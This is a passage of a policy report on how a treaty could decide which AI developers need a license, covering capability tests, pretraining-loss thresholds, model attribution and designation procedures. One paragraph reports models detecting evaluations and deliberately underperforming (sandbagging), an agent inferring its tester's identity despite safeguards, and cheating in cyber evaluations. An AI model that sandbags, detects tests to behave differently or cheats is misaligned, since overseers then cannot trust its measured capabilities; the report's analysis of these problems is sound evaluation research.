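The most serious objection is about timing. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, when OpenAI already had a version close to release. A license required before development can't depend on the result of a test done that late.

The objection is weaker for a developer license than for a license attached to one model, because regulators can use the test of one model to decide whether its developer may train the next. This still leaves a real gap, because a developer could train its first dangerous model without a license. If success on Zero Energy had triggered the license requirement, OpenAI would not have needed a license to train GPT-6 Astra, since GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt.

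A treaty could narrow the gap by setting the test well below the level of capability that causes concern. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed one of the institute's earlier attack simulations in spring 2026, so a treaty using that easier test would have covered the company some months before GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy. OpenAI may already have begun training GPT-6 Astra by then.

Drafters could also use forecasts, which a developer makes by training several small models with the methods it plans to use for the large one and extending the trend. Suppose runs of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations give prediction errors of 1.00, 0.92 and 0.86. The first tenfold increase in compute reduces the error by 0.08 and the second by 0.06, or three quarters as much. If the pattern continues, the next two reductions will be 0.045 and about 0.034, so a run of 10^26 operations will have an error of about 0.78.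 Such curves, called scaling laws, have fitted language models well. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that they let regulators roughly predict what a new model would be like from the resources used to make it, as long as most progress came from larger training runs.

It is much harder to predict a particular ability, such as breaking into a network, from the error. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of predicting benchmark scores. Some predict the score directly from compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on human judgments, and then predict the score from that. The paper checked the methods by using them to forecast results that were already known (backtesting). A forecast for a license would be harder, because it would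 concern abilities that no model has yet shown. So the rule shouldn't wait until a developer thinks its model will probably pass. It could require a license whenever the chance is above, say, 10 percent, and let the regulator challenge the estimate.

### Firms that would rather not know

Requiring a license only when a developer knows its model has dangerous abilities punishes more careful firms and gives developers a reason not to look for those abilities. This incentive worried Ball and Ramakrishnan. For example, if two developers have equally dangerous models, one might spend $5 million looking for dangerous abilities, find them and have to get a license, while the other never looks and can truthfully say that it knows of none.

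A regulator can remove most of the incentive by making the test compulsory. Developers would have to test their models if they met some other criterion, such as a training run above 10^25 operations or yearly research spending above $1 billion, and the result would decide whether they need a license. Mistakes in choosing who must test would do little harm. Firm D, the retailer, would have to test its model because of its 2×10^25 run, but it would not need a license if the model failed the test. Regulators can also test released models themselves, as the UK institute has done with several open Chinese ones, but a small developer that keeps its model private would still escape testing.

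The treaty could go further and treat every untested model above those limits as if it had passed. Firms would then have a reason to test, but they would have to show that a model *can't* do something. One success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on LessWrong, says that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releasing models partly by arguing that the risk is below some limit, and warns that tests hard enough to support such arguments are running out. The research organization METR, which tests models for their ability to speed up AI research, similarly finds in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

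Results depend heavily on how much computing time the testers allow. The UK institute found that raising the usual limits changes both the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve and how fast the frontier seems to move. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded in at most 5 of its 11 runs if the institute had stopped every run at $200, because the median cost was $429. A treaty would therefore have to set a budget for each test and allow more computing within it as prices fall, since attackers will benefit from the lower prices too.

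A model may score lower on a test than it could, either because its developer trained it to or because it detects the test and deliberately underperforms. Researchers call this sandbagging. In 2025 the institute evaluated ten methods for detecting it. In April 2026 an AI agent inside one of the institute's closed test environments worked out the organization's name, despite measures meant to prevent that, so evaluators can't assume that models are unable to detect testing. Tests can also overstate a model's ability. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which may make a model look more skilled than it is. Regulators would need to read the records of each run as well as the scores.

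### Pretraining loss as an early measure

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure that developers can take before a model is finished. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that developers should compare how well their models do this. The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity:

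loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and *N* is the number of tokens in a text the model did not see in training. A lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear below 0.8. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects more of them between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). OpenAI proposes that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and don't cross them until they reach a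 set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. One example of a milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

Pachocki proposed a limit on development, but the same loss threshold could serve as a license trigger. It has two advantages over a compute threshold. It doesn't weaken as training becomes more efficient, because better algorithms lower the loss a model reaches with the same compute. A developer can also forecast the loss from small runs, then check it during pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins.

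Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a basis for limits. The most serious is that it doesn't measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The comparisons in the table come from 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability.

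| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A threshold between o3 and GPT-4.5 would have covered the weaker model and exempted the stronger one. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, finds that OpenAI's own figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later.

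Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress doesn't show up in a model's loss. Among open reasoning models with equally good base models, scores on Epoch's index rose about half as fast as at the open frontier (95 percent interval: 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov isn't sure that closed models behave the same way. If they do, a loss threshold would let unlicensed developers keep improving their models at roughly half the frontier's rate.

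The other two drawbacks Kaplan raises concern how firms would respond. Firms could easily make the reported loss worse without weakening the model, or they could move their effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

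*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports a limit on loss as one part of a wider scheme, but gives a crude example of how a developer could game it. The developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to every token containing a Z, which would make its loss infinite because −ln 0 is infinite. This trick would be obvious, but subtler ones exist. The paper suggests that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to bring out abilities that its developer has hidden.

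Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 69. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.69 and 0.53. Regulators could fix this by dividing total loss by the number of characters instead and using one shared set of texts, which Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could assemble fairly easily. No such correction helps with reinforcement learning, so loss can serve as an early warning but can't replace tests of the finished model.

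### Firms B, E and F

A compute threshold of 10^26 operations misses firm B, but an absolute test that frontier models pass, a relative test, or an index would cover it. B would also have to take the test, because its training run uses more than 10^25 operations and it spends $3 billion a year on research. But unless B had forecast the result, it could have trained its first frontier model without a license.

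Capability is the only trigger so far that covers E because of the model it produced. A relative test would need some margin, since E's model is near the frontier but not at it. Identifying E is harder, because its own training run and budget are both too small to require it to test its model. The regulator can run the test itself if E releases the model, but may never learn that the model exists if E keeps it private.

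F's model is two years old. It would still pass an absolute test that it passed when new, but it would probably fail a relative one. The relative test may well be right here. If algorithms have improved sixfold a year, a developer could now match F's run of 3×10^26 operations with about 8×10^24, for around $12 million. Open models have trailed the frontier by less than a year, at least on cybersecurity, so a thief could probably download something just as good instead of stealing F's model. But Ivanov's result suggests that new kinds of training can make an old base model considerably stronger, so the regulator should test F's model after applying current methods to it, and not rely on its score from two years ago.

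## Developers that build on another firm's model

A license trigger based on training compute or capability needs a rule for deciding whose model it is, because these are facts about a model, whereas revenue and spending are facts about a company. The answer is obvious when one company trains a model from scratch and sells it, but less obvious when a ministry pays a contractor to do the training, or when a startup downloads an open model and trains it further, as firm E did.

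### The EU's definition of a provider

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider". A provider is any person, company, public authority or other body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, even for free. Unlike the New York and Illinois laws, the Act includes government bodies in its definition.

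The definition probably leaves out firm C, which has a frontier model but no product. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), internal use counts as placing a model on the market only if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. A treaty that borrowed the definition would have to drop the market condition, because developers would need the license before they had anything to release.

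The guidelines, published in July 2025, also give a rough test for whether a model is general-purpose: it took more than 10^23 operations to train, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because that is typical for a model with a billion parameters. Its consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The test has exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it took 10^24 operations to train, and one trained with less than 10^23 may be general-purpose if it has wide abilities. At the rental prices used earlier, 10^23 operations cost about $140,000, so this threshold would be far too low for a license.

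When one company hires another to develop a model and then releases it, the Commission treats the first company as the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. This rule suits product law, since customers deal with the company whose name is on the product, but it works less well for a developer license. The contractor has the researchers and, at least during training, the model itself, so a thief would probably target the contractor. SB 53 has the opposite weakness because it covers the person who "has trained" the model, which could leave out a ministry that paid for all the work and chose what to build. A treaty should require a license from both the organization that commissions a model and the one that trains it.

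### The one-third rule

The European Commission treats a company that modifies another firm's model as the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

The guidelines use a share because the same amount of extra data takes more compute on a larger model. By the usual formula for training compute, if the number of parameters stays the same:

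modifier's share = new training tokens ÷ original training tokens

If the original developer used 30 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to use more than 10 trillion to become a provider. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are that large now, but expects more in future. Even a modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes.

Firm E is not a provider because it added only 3×10^24 operations to a model trained with 8×10^25, or 3.75 percent of the original training compute. To become one, it would need to add about 2.7×10^25 operations, which would cost about $37 million, nearly three quarters of its yearly research budget.

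A different limit applies if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute. If that model poses systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations, the limit is a third of 10^25, or 3.3×10^24. E is just below that. At 4×10^24 operations, E would have been a provider if the original model's compute couldn't be found or estimated, but far from one if the original developer had published the figure.

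The rule also lets modifiers add more compute when the base model took more compute to train. Someone who started from a model trained with 4×10^26 operations could add 1.3×10^26, more than California's threshold, without becoming a provider in the EU.

Companies could also pass a threshold together without any of them being responsible. Suppose one company trains a model with 8×10^24 operations and another adds 2.5×10^24. The total is 1.05×10^25, but the first company stayed below 10^25 and the second added only 31 percent of the original compute. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, describes a rule for this case that was in the consultation draft but not in the final guidelines. A modifier would have taken on the duties for systemic risk if its work pushed the combined total past 10^25. Hacker and Holweg approved of the rule because it would have stopped companies from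 avoiding those duties by dividing up development.

The one-third rule seems not to have changed in 2026. The EU amended the AI Act in July, but the summary in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the definition of a provider. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has also explained, in published answers to common questions, that responsibility may depend on who controls the resulting system as well as on how much it changed. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026, but its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

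### Whether California counts the base model

SB 53 has no rule about shares. In the text on CounselStack, its compute count covers "the original training run" as well as a developer's changes to a "preceding foundation model", apparently no matter who did the original run. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, and a company that downloads a model has used none of the compute that produced it. The better reading is therefore that the base model's compute counts toward whether the new model is a frontier model, but not toward whether the company that modified it is a frontier developer.

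E is exempt on either reading because the total, 8.3×10^25 operations, is below the threshold. If E had started from firm F's model instead, the result would be a frontier model at 3.03×10^26 operations, but E would probably still be exempt because it would have done only 1 percent of the computation. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25, E's status would depend on which reading a court adopted.

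California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos instead suggest counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute. They estimate that fine-tuning with about 14.4 percent of that compute improves performance by a statistically significant amount, roughly 2 percent. Their examples of fine-tuned models predate o1 and the heavy use of reinforcement learning, so a smaller share might matter more today. E is below both limits.

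### Distillation

A developer can benefit from another firm's training run without having a copy of the model. In distillation, the developer sends a strong model (the teacher) many questions, collects the answers, and trains a smaller model (the student) to produce similar ones. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with far less compute than the teacher's training took.

Suppose a startup trains a student model with 30 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens generated by firm A's model. The training takes 6 × 3×10^10 × 10^12 = 1.8×10^23 operations. If A's model has 200 billion active parameters, generating the tokens takes 2 × 2×10^11 × 10^12 = 4×10^23. The total is 5.8×10^23, about a seven-hundredth of the 4×10^26 operations that A used. The student won't match A's model at everything, but its developer's compute is a very poor guide to what it can do.

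The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data, including answers the developer discards, but not the compute used to train the model that generated the data. If a developer starts from another model's parameters, the compute used to produce those parameters does count. A developer that distilled A by training on its answers would therefore report 5.8×10^23 operations, while one that started from A's parameters would report more than 4×10^26. Any threshold between those figures gives developers a reason to distill.

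Pistillo and Villalobos would adjust for reuse by assuming it cuts compute by up to a factor of ten. That would raise the student's total to 5.8×10^24, still below 10^25. Hacker and Holweg suggest a simpler correction. They would presume that a distilled model has its teacher's capabilities unless there is evidence that it doesn't.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the amendments of March 2026 replaced its definition with California's, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The reason seems to have been consistency between the states, not a finding that distilled models are safe. Illinois uses the same definition, so none of the three states' laws mentions distillation.

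Requiring a license for every developer that distills a frontier model would cover far too many developers, including shops that only need a chatbot to handle refunds. Developers may also distill a model by accident, because the web contains a lot of AI-written text. The Commission similarly excludes publicly available synthetic data from its count because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text.

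It may be easier to require the original model's developer to report customers who appear to be copying the model. That developer would already hold a license, which could include this duty, and it can see who is sending its model millions of questions. This wouldn't help with open models, which anyone can run privately.

### Cursor and Kimi

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes software for programmers, released a coding model called Composer 2. After users found references in it to Kimi, a series of open models from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model. By his figure, Cursor used about three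 times as much compute as Moonshot, which is about nine times what the one-third rule requires.

The resulting model was strong. It scored 61.3 on Cursor's own coding benchmark, compared with 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Cursor's previous model had scored 44.2. A company's own benchmark is weak evidence, but Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on the same base and released in May, came third in an outside ranking of coding agents (*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*). Cursor's own training accounted for 85 percent of the compute behind Composer 2.5, according to handyai's *Model Drop* (2026).

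If a treaty attributed Composer 2 only to the original trainer, Moonshot would be responsible for it. China's regulator would then be answerable for a model that an American company had mostly trained, and would have no power to inspect that company. A third firm, Fireworks AI, was also involved. Moonshot said Cursor had used Kimi through Fireworks AI's reinforcement learning platform under an authorized commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026). When it is unclear who modified a model, the Commission suggests looking at who controls the model's parameters, which is a sensible way to separate a developer from a company that rents out machines.

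A treaty that copied the EU's approach might still not cover Cursor, because a coding model may not count as general-purpose. Hacker and Holweg criticize the consultation draft for treating models that can only write code as narrow, even though banks, hospitals and weapons run on code. Their objection is stronger now that AI models can break into hardened networks, which depends heavily on coding.

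### Three rules of attribution

A treaty could attribute a modified model to the original trainer alone, to anyone whose share of the compute is large enough, or to anyone whose changes add a dangerous capability. The table shows whether each rule would make the later developer responsible. A later developer held responsible would need a license if the model also met the treaty's trigger.

| Later developer | Original trainer only | More than a third of the original compute | Adds a dangerous capability |
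|---|---|---|---|
| Firm E | No | No | Yes, if its own training added the capability |
| Cursor, with Composer 2 | No | Yes | Only if tests show that it did |
| The startup that distilled A's model | Only for its own small run | Only for its own small run | Yes, if the student learned the capability |
| A hospital that fine-tunes an open model to summarize patient notes | No | No | No, but it might have to test |

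A rule that makes only the original trainer responsible requires almost no needless licenses, but it misses E and Cursor. It also leaves nobody responsible if the original trainer has closed or is in a country outside the treaty. The Commission holds that an original developer can't reasonably foresee how a large modification will change the risk, which also counts against this rule.

A threshold based on compute share covers Cursor, and the share is easy to calculate in advance. It would also cover a company that uses a lot of compute to improve a large open model's translation, even if the work adds nothing dangerous. More seriously, the threshold misses small modifications with large effects. Hacker and Holweg point to research on emergent misalignment, in which a little fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in unexpected ways. Lowering the threshold from a third to 3 percent would cover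 E, but also many more companies with harmless products, and it still wouldn't cover the distilling startup.

The capability rule is the only one that can cover both E and the startup. It would require few unnecessary licenses but a lot of testing, since a regulator can't know which of thousands of modifiers have added something dangerous until somebody tests their models. Those tests also happen after training, which is too late for a license that developers need before it. As a compromise, Hacker and Holweg propose that the EU treat a modifier as a provider if it passes the one-third line or if a structured review of what could go wrong finds a major new risk. A company can do much of that review before training by looking at its data and its aims, though it has an interest in finding no such risk.

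A regulator can test an open base model before most companies have modified it. It could publish a list of open models that are close to a dangerous capability, and require a license from anyone who plans to train a listed model with more than perhaps 10^24 further operations. That much compute costs about $1.4 million, so the hospital would be exempt but E would need a license. The rule would sometimes require a harmless translation company to get a license, and it would miss anyone who removed a model's safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning. Distillation from closed models would still need a separate rule.

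## Designation by name

A treaty could also have an authority designate organizations by name, so that a developer needs a license only once the authority decides that it does. Under automatic coverage, a developer needs a license as soon as it crosses a numerical threshold, without anyone having to decide. A rebuttable presumption also starts from a threshold, but lets a developer show that the threshold is misleading in its case.

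The table applies each method to two of the test firms, with the number set at 10^25 operations of a firm's own training.

| | Automatic coverage | Rebuttable presumption | Designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the authority does nothing | Every firm above the number needs a license | Every firm above the number needs a license | Nobody needs a license |
| Who has to make a case | Nobody | A developer that wants to be exempt | The authority |
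| Firm D (2×10^25, two years behind) | Covered | Covered until it shows how far behind it is | Probably never named |
| Firm E (3×10^24, near the frontier) | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, if the authority learns of its model |

An authority's inaction is harmful when developers need the license before they start. If the authority takes four months to decide whether to name a developer, that developer can train without a license in the meantime.

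### How the EU presumes and designates

The EU's AI Act combines a presumption with designation. Both apply to models, but a treaty could use the same procedure for organizations.

Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). The act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. As the most advanced models improve, this presumption will be wrong about more and more models unless the threshold is raised. The Commission can raise it by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member governments can block.

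*Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Recital 112 of the act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, explains that the deadline is early because training takes considerable planning and providers allocate the compute in advance. If a company approves a run of 3×10^25 operations on March 1 and plans to start it in June, its notice is due by March 15. A licensing treaty could use the same deadline for applications.

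With its notice, the provider can submit arguments that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the model keeps its status if the Commission finds the arguments too weak. D would have a good case because its model is two years behind, but B would not, even though it used far less compute than A.

The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the act lists the criteria, which are the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, reach in the EU market, and the number of registered users. The benchmark criterion also covers how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use, and either can be decisive, according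 to Commission guidance.

The criteria about users suit a law on products but, like revenue, are a poor guide to danger during development. The benchmark criterion is more useful because it would let the Commission designate a model like E's on its test results alone, except that the Commission's guidelines would not treat E as the provider.

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

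### The presumption since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff a few days before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

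As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that any provider has rebutted the presumption, or that the Commission has designated a model below 10^25. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which announced the new powers, does not mention either, or the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish. The scientific panel, whose 60 experts can trigger a designation, had only just held its first meeting.

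Rijo reports that Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 by June 2025, so there were many possible candidates. But Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to publish a provider's arguments, so a provider could have tried and failed, or even succeeded, without the public knowing. Companies also have a commercial reason not to try, because a developer would normally have to prove that its model is clearly worse than its competitors' to rebut the presumption. A license would be a heavier burden than the EU's duties, so more firms would probably make the argument under a treaty.

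### Gatekeepers and global banks

The EU has more experience with naming companies under its Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest online platforms treat rivals and customers. The act calls these companies gatekeepers. It presumes that a company is one if it meets two sets of figures:

- turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, with the same service in at least three member states
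- at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users of that service in the EU, in each of the last three years

A company that meets the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to decide. In September 2023 the Commission named Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Samsung's web browser had also met the thresholds, but Samsung persuaded the Commission that businesses did not depend on the browser to reach customers. The Commission can also designate services below the thresholds, as it did in April 2024 with iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system, which had slightly too few users but eleven times the required number of business users.

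ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, challenged its designation in court. Its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, and it argued that its high market value came mostly from its business in China. It also described TikTok as a challenger to established platforms. The EU's General Court refused to suspend the designation during the case and rejected the challenge in July 2024, after eight months, which is fast for such a case. It noted that TikTok had quickly reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram in Europe. ByteDance then appealed to the Court of Justice.

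Firm B might similarly argue that it is a small challenger to Firm A. That argument deserves consideration in competition law, which aims to protect challengers. A developer license, however, is meant to control danger, and a challenger's model can be just as dangerous as the leader's.

Banking regulators use a formula instead. Every November the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, publishes a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage to the world economy. The formula comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and has 13 indicators in five categories, each category counting for a fifth of the score. A bank's score on an indicator is its share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. The table shows this calculation for an invented bank.

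| Category | Main indicators | Bank's share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 2.0% |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms | 1.5% |
| Substitutability | Payments, custody, underwriting, trading | 1.0% |
| Complexity | Derivatives and assets that are hard to value | 1.2% |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims and liabilities | 0.8% |
| Score | Average of the five | 1.3%, or 130 basis points |

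A bank that scores at least 130 basis points goes on the list. Listed banks must hold extra capital equal to 1 to 3.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets, depending on their score. The 2024 list had 29 banks.

Because the scores are shares of a total, they would not change if every bank doubled in size. A similar formula for AI developers would avoid the drift that affects fixed compute and spending thresholds. The board only publishes the names, and national regulators make the banks hold the capital, a division of labor that would also suit a treaty.

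However, this method requires the authority to know every candidate. Banks already need licenses and report their figures to a regulator, so the regulator does not have to search for them. The authority may not know about an AI developer that has never applied for anything. E would also score close to zero on any indicator of size, since it accounts for less than 0.2 percent of the six test firms' AI research spending. Bank supervisors can use their judgment to add a bank that scores too low, and the first list, in 2011, included two banks at the request of their home supervisors. A treaty would have to give the authority a similar power to cover E.

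### The White House Accord

A government can also invite companies to bind themselves, in which case the list consists of those that accept. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Elon Musk signed for xAI, but other accounts instead list SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier that year.

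The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. It creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it, according to *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The text sets no penalties or timeline, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

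Microsoft and Amazon, which both train their own models, are the most obvious absentees. According to Stan, Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text, but neither company signed. Safe Superintelligence, the closest real counterpart to firm C, isn't on the list, nor is any foreign developer. The accord contains no coverage rule, so readers can't use it to tell whether an absent company should have signed.

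Nvidia is a less obvious signatory because it mainly sells chips. It publishes open models, under the name Nemotron, and so might count as a developer, but it seems to have signed because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped to organize the accord. The idea began with a conversation that Mark Zuckerberg had at a state dinner, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft. Stan adds that Huang helped to shape the text and gather support for it. A treaty would have good reason to give chipmakers duties, such as refusing to supply unlicensed developers, but chipmakers wouldn't need a developer license to carry out those duties.

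Other recent lists from the same administration look different. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge about electricity prices in March, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test early versions of their models (giga.law, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). Only Google and xAI are on all three lists. Some of the variation is reasonable, since a pledge about data centers concerns different companies from one about safety audits, and OpenAI and Anthropic already had testing agreements. These reasons don't explain why Microsoft agreed to testing in May but stayed out of the accord in September.

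Invitation is fast. Zuckerberg's idea became a signed text in about a week, whereas the FRONTIER Act has been in committee since July. Zuckerberg also presented the accord as a start that the whole industry could join. For a license, though, a list that companies can decline to join is nearly useless, because the developer most in need of supervision may be the one that declines. Companies on the list also gain influence over the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House discussed frontier regulation with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in August, and that smaller labs were unhappy that the resulting rules stayed private.

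### Naming firms in a treaty

E is the best argument for giving a treaty body the power to name firms. No threshold for compute, spending or revenue covers it, and a capability test covers it only if somebody runs the test. The body could name E within weeks of seeing its benchmark results or hearing from a former employee. E would already have trained one strong model without a license, but it would need a license for the next. The body could also name a state laboratory that has no revenue and publishes no budget. The list would be short if Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that only a handful of firms work at the frontier.

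The main objection is that states would bargain over their own companies. Suppose B and C are in rival countries. Each government would want the other's firm to need a license and its own to be exempt. If they can't agree to name both, they may agree to name neither, and two firms at the frontier would then train models without oversight. States also bargain over thresholds, but a threshold applies to every country's firms, including ones that don't exist yet, so it is harder to use one to favor a particular firm.

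The bank list shows that this worry is realistic and that a formula can limit the problem. In 2022 the Basel Committee agreed to calculate a second score for banks in the euro area's banking union, treating much of their cross-border business within the union as domestic. European authorities had wanted this for years. The second score can reduce the extra capital a bank must hold, but it can't take the bank off the list.

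How much bargaining matters depends on who names the firms. A firm's home government knows it best and has the most reason to protect it. If naming requires unanimity among the treaty's members, that government has a veto. If a council of 20 states can name a firm by a two-thirds majority (14 votes), the home government can still block the decision with six allies. If the treaty's technical staff choose the names and the council can only overturn them by the same majority, the home government needs 13 allies.

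The Chemical Weapons Convention has a reversed vote of this kind. When one member demands a surprise inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how the rule would work in a serious dispute. Powerful states might also refuse to join a treaty that let international staff designate their companies for licensing.

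They might accept it more readily if the treaty limited the staff's discretion. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold et al., 2025) suggests a purpose clause for regulators who update the scope of an AI law, which would let them extend it only to the most advanced models in some domain or to those that substantially increase a specified risk. A treaty could similarly let the staff name a developer only if it has produced, or is likely to produce, a model near the frontier, and require them to publish their reasons. That would cover E and rule out naming D just because it is rich. Weil and colleagues also point out that exemptions can be temporary. If D rebutted a presumption, its exemption could expire after a year, in case D started to catch up.

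A named firm would need somewhere to appeal, or national courts might refuse to enforce the list. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice struck down EU measures freezing the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the UN Security Council's terrorism sanctions list, because he had no fair chance to answer the evidence. Soon afterwards, the Security Council appointed an independent ombudsperson to review such cases. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless every member of the sanctions committee opposes it or one of them refers the case to the full Council.

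The duty to hold a developer license should stay in force during an appeal, as ByteDance's designation did, because a firm could otherwise finish training before the hearing. Eight months is a long delay in AI for a firm that goes on to win, so a panel should have to decide within perhaps 60 days. The most difficult appeals would concern secret laboratories, because other governments might know about them only from spies and would be reluctant to show a panel the evidence.

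## Firms that grow, shrink, merge or fail

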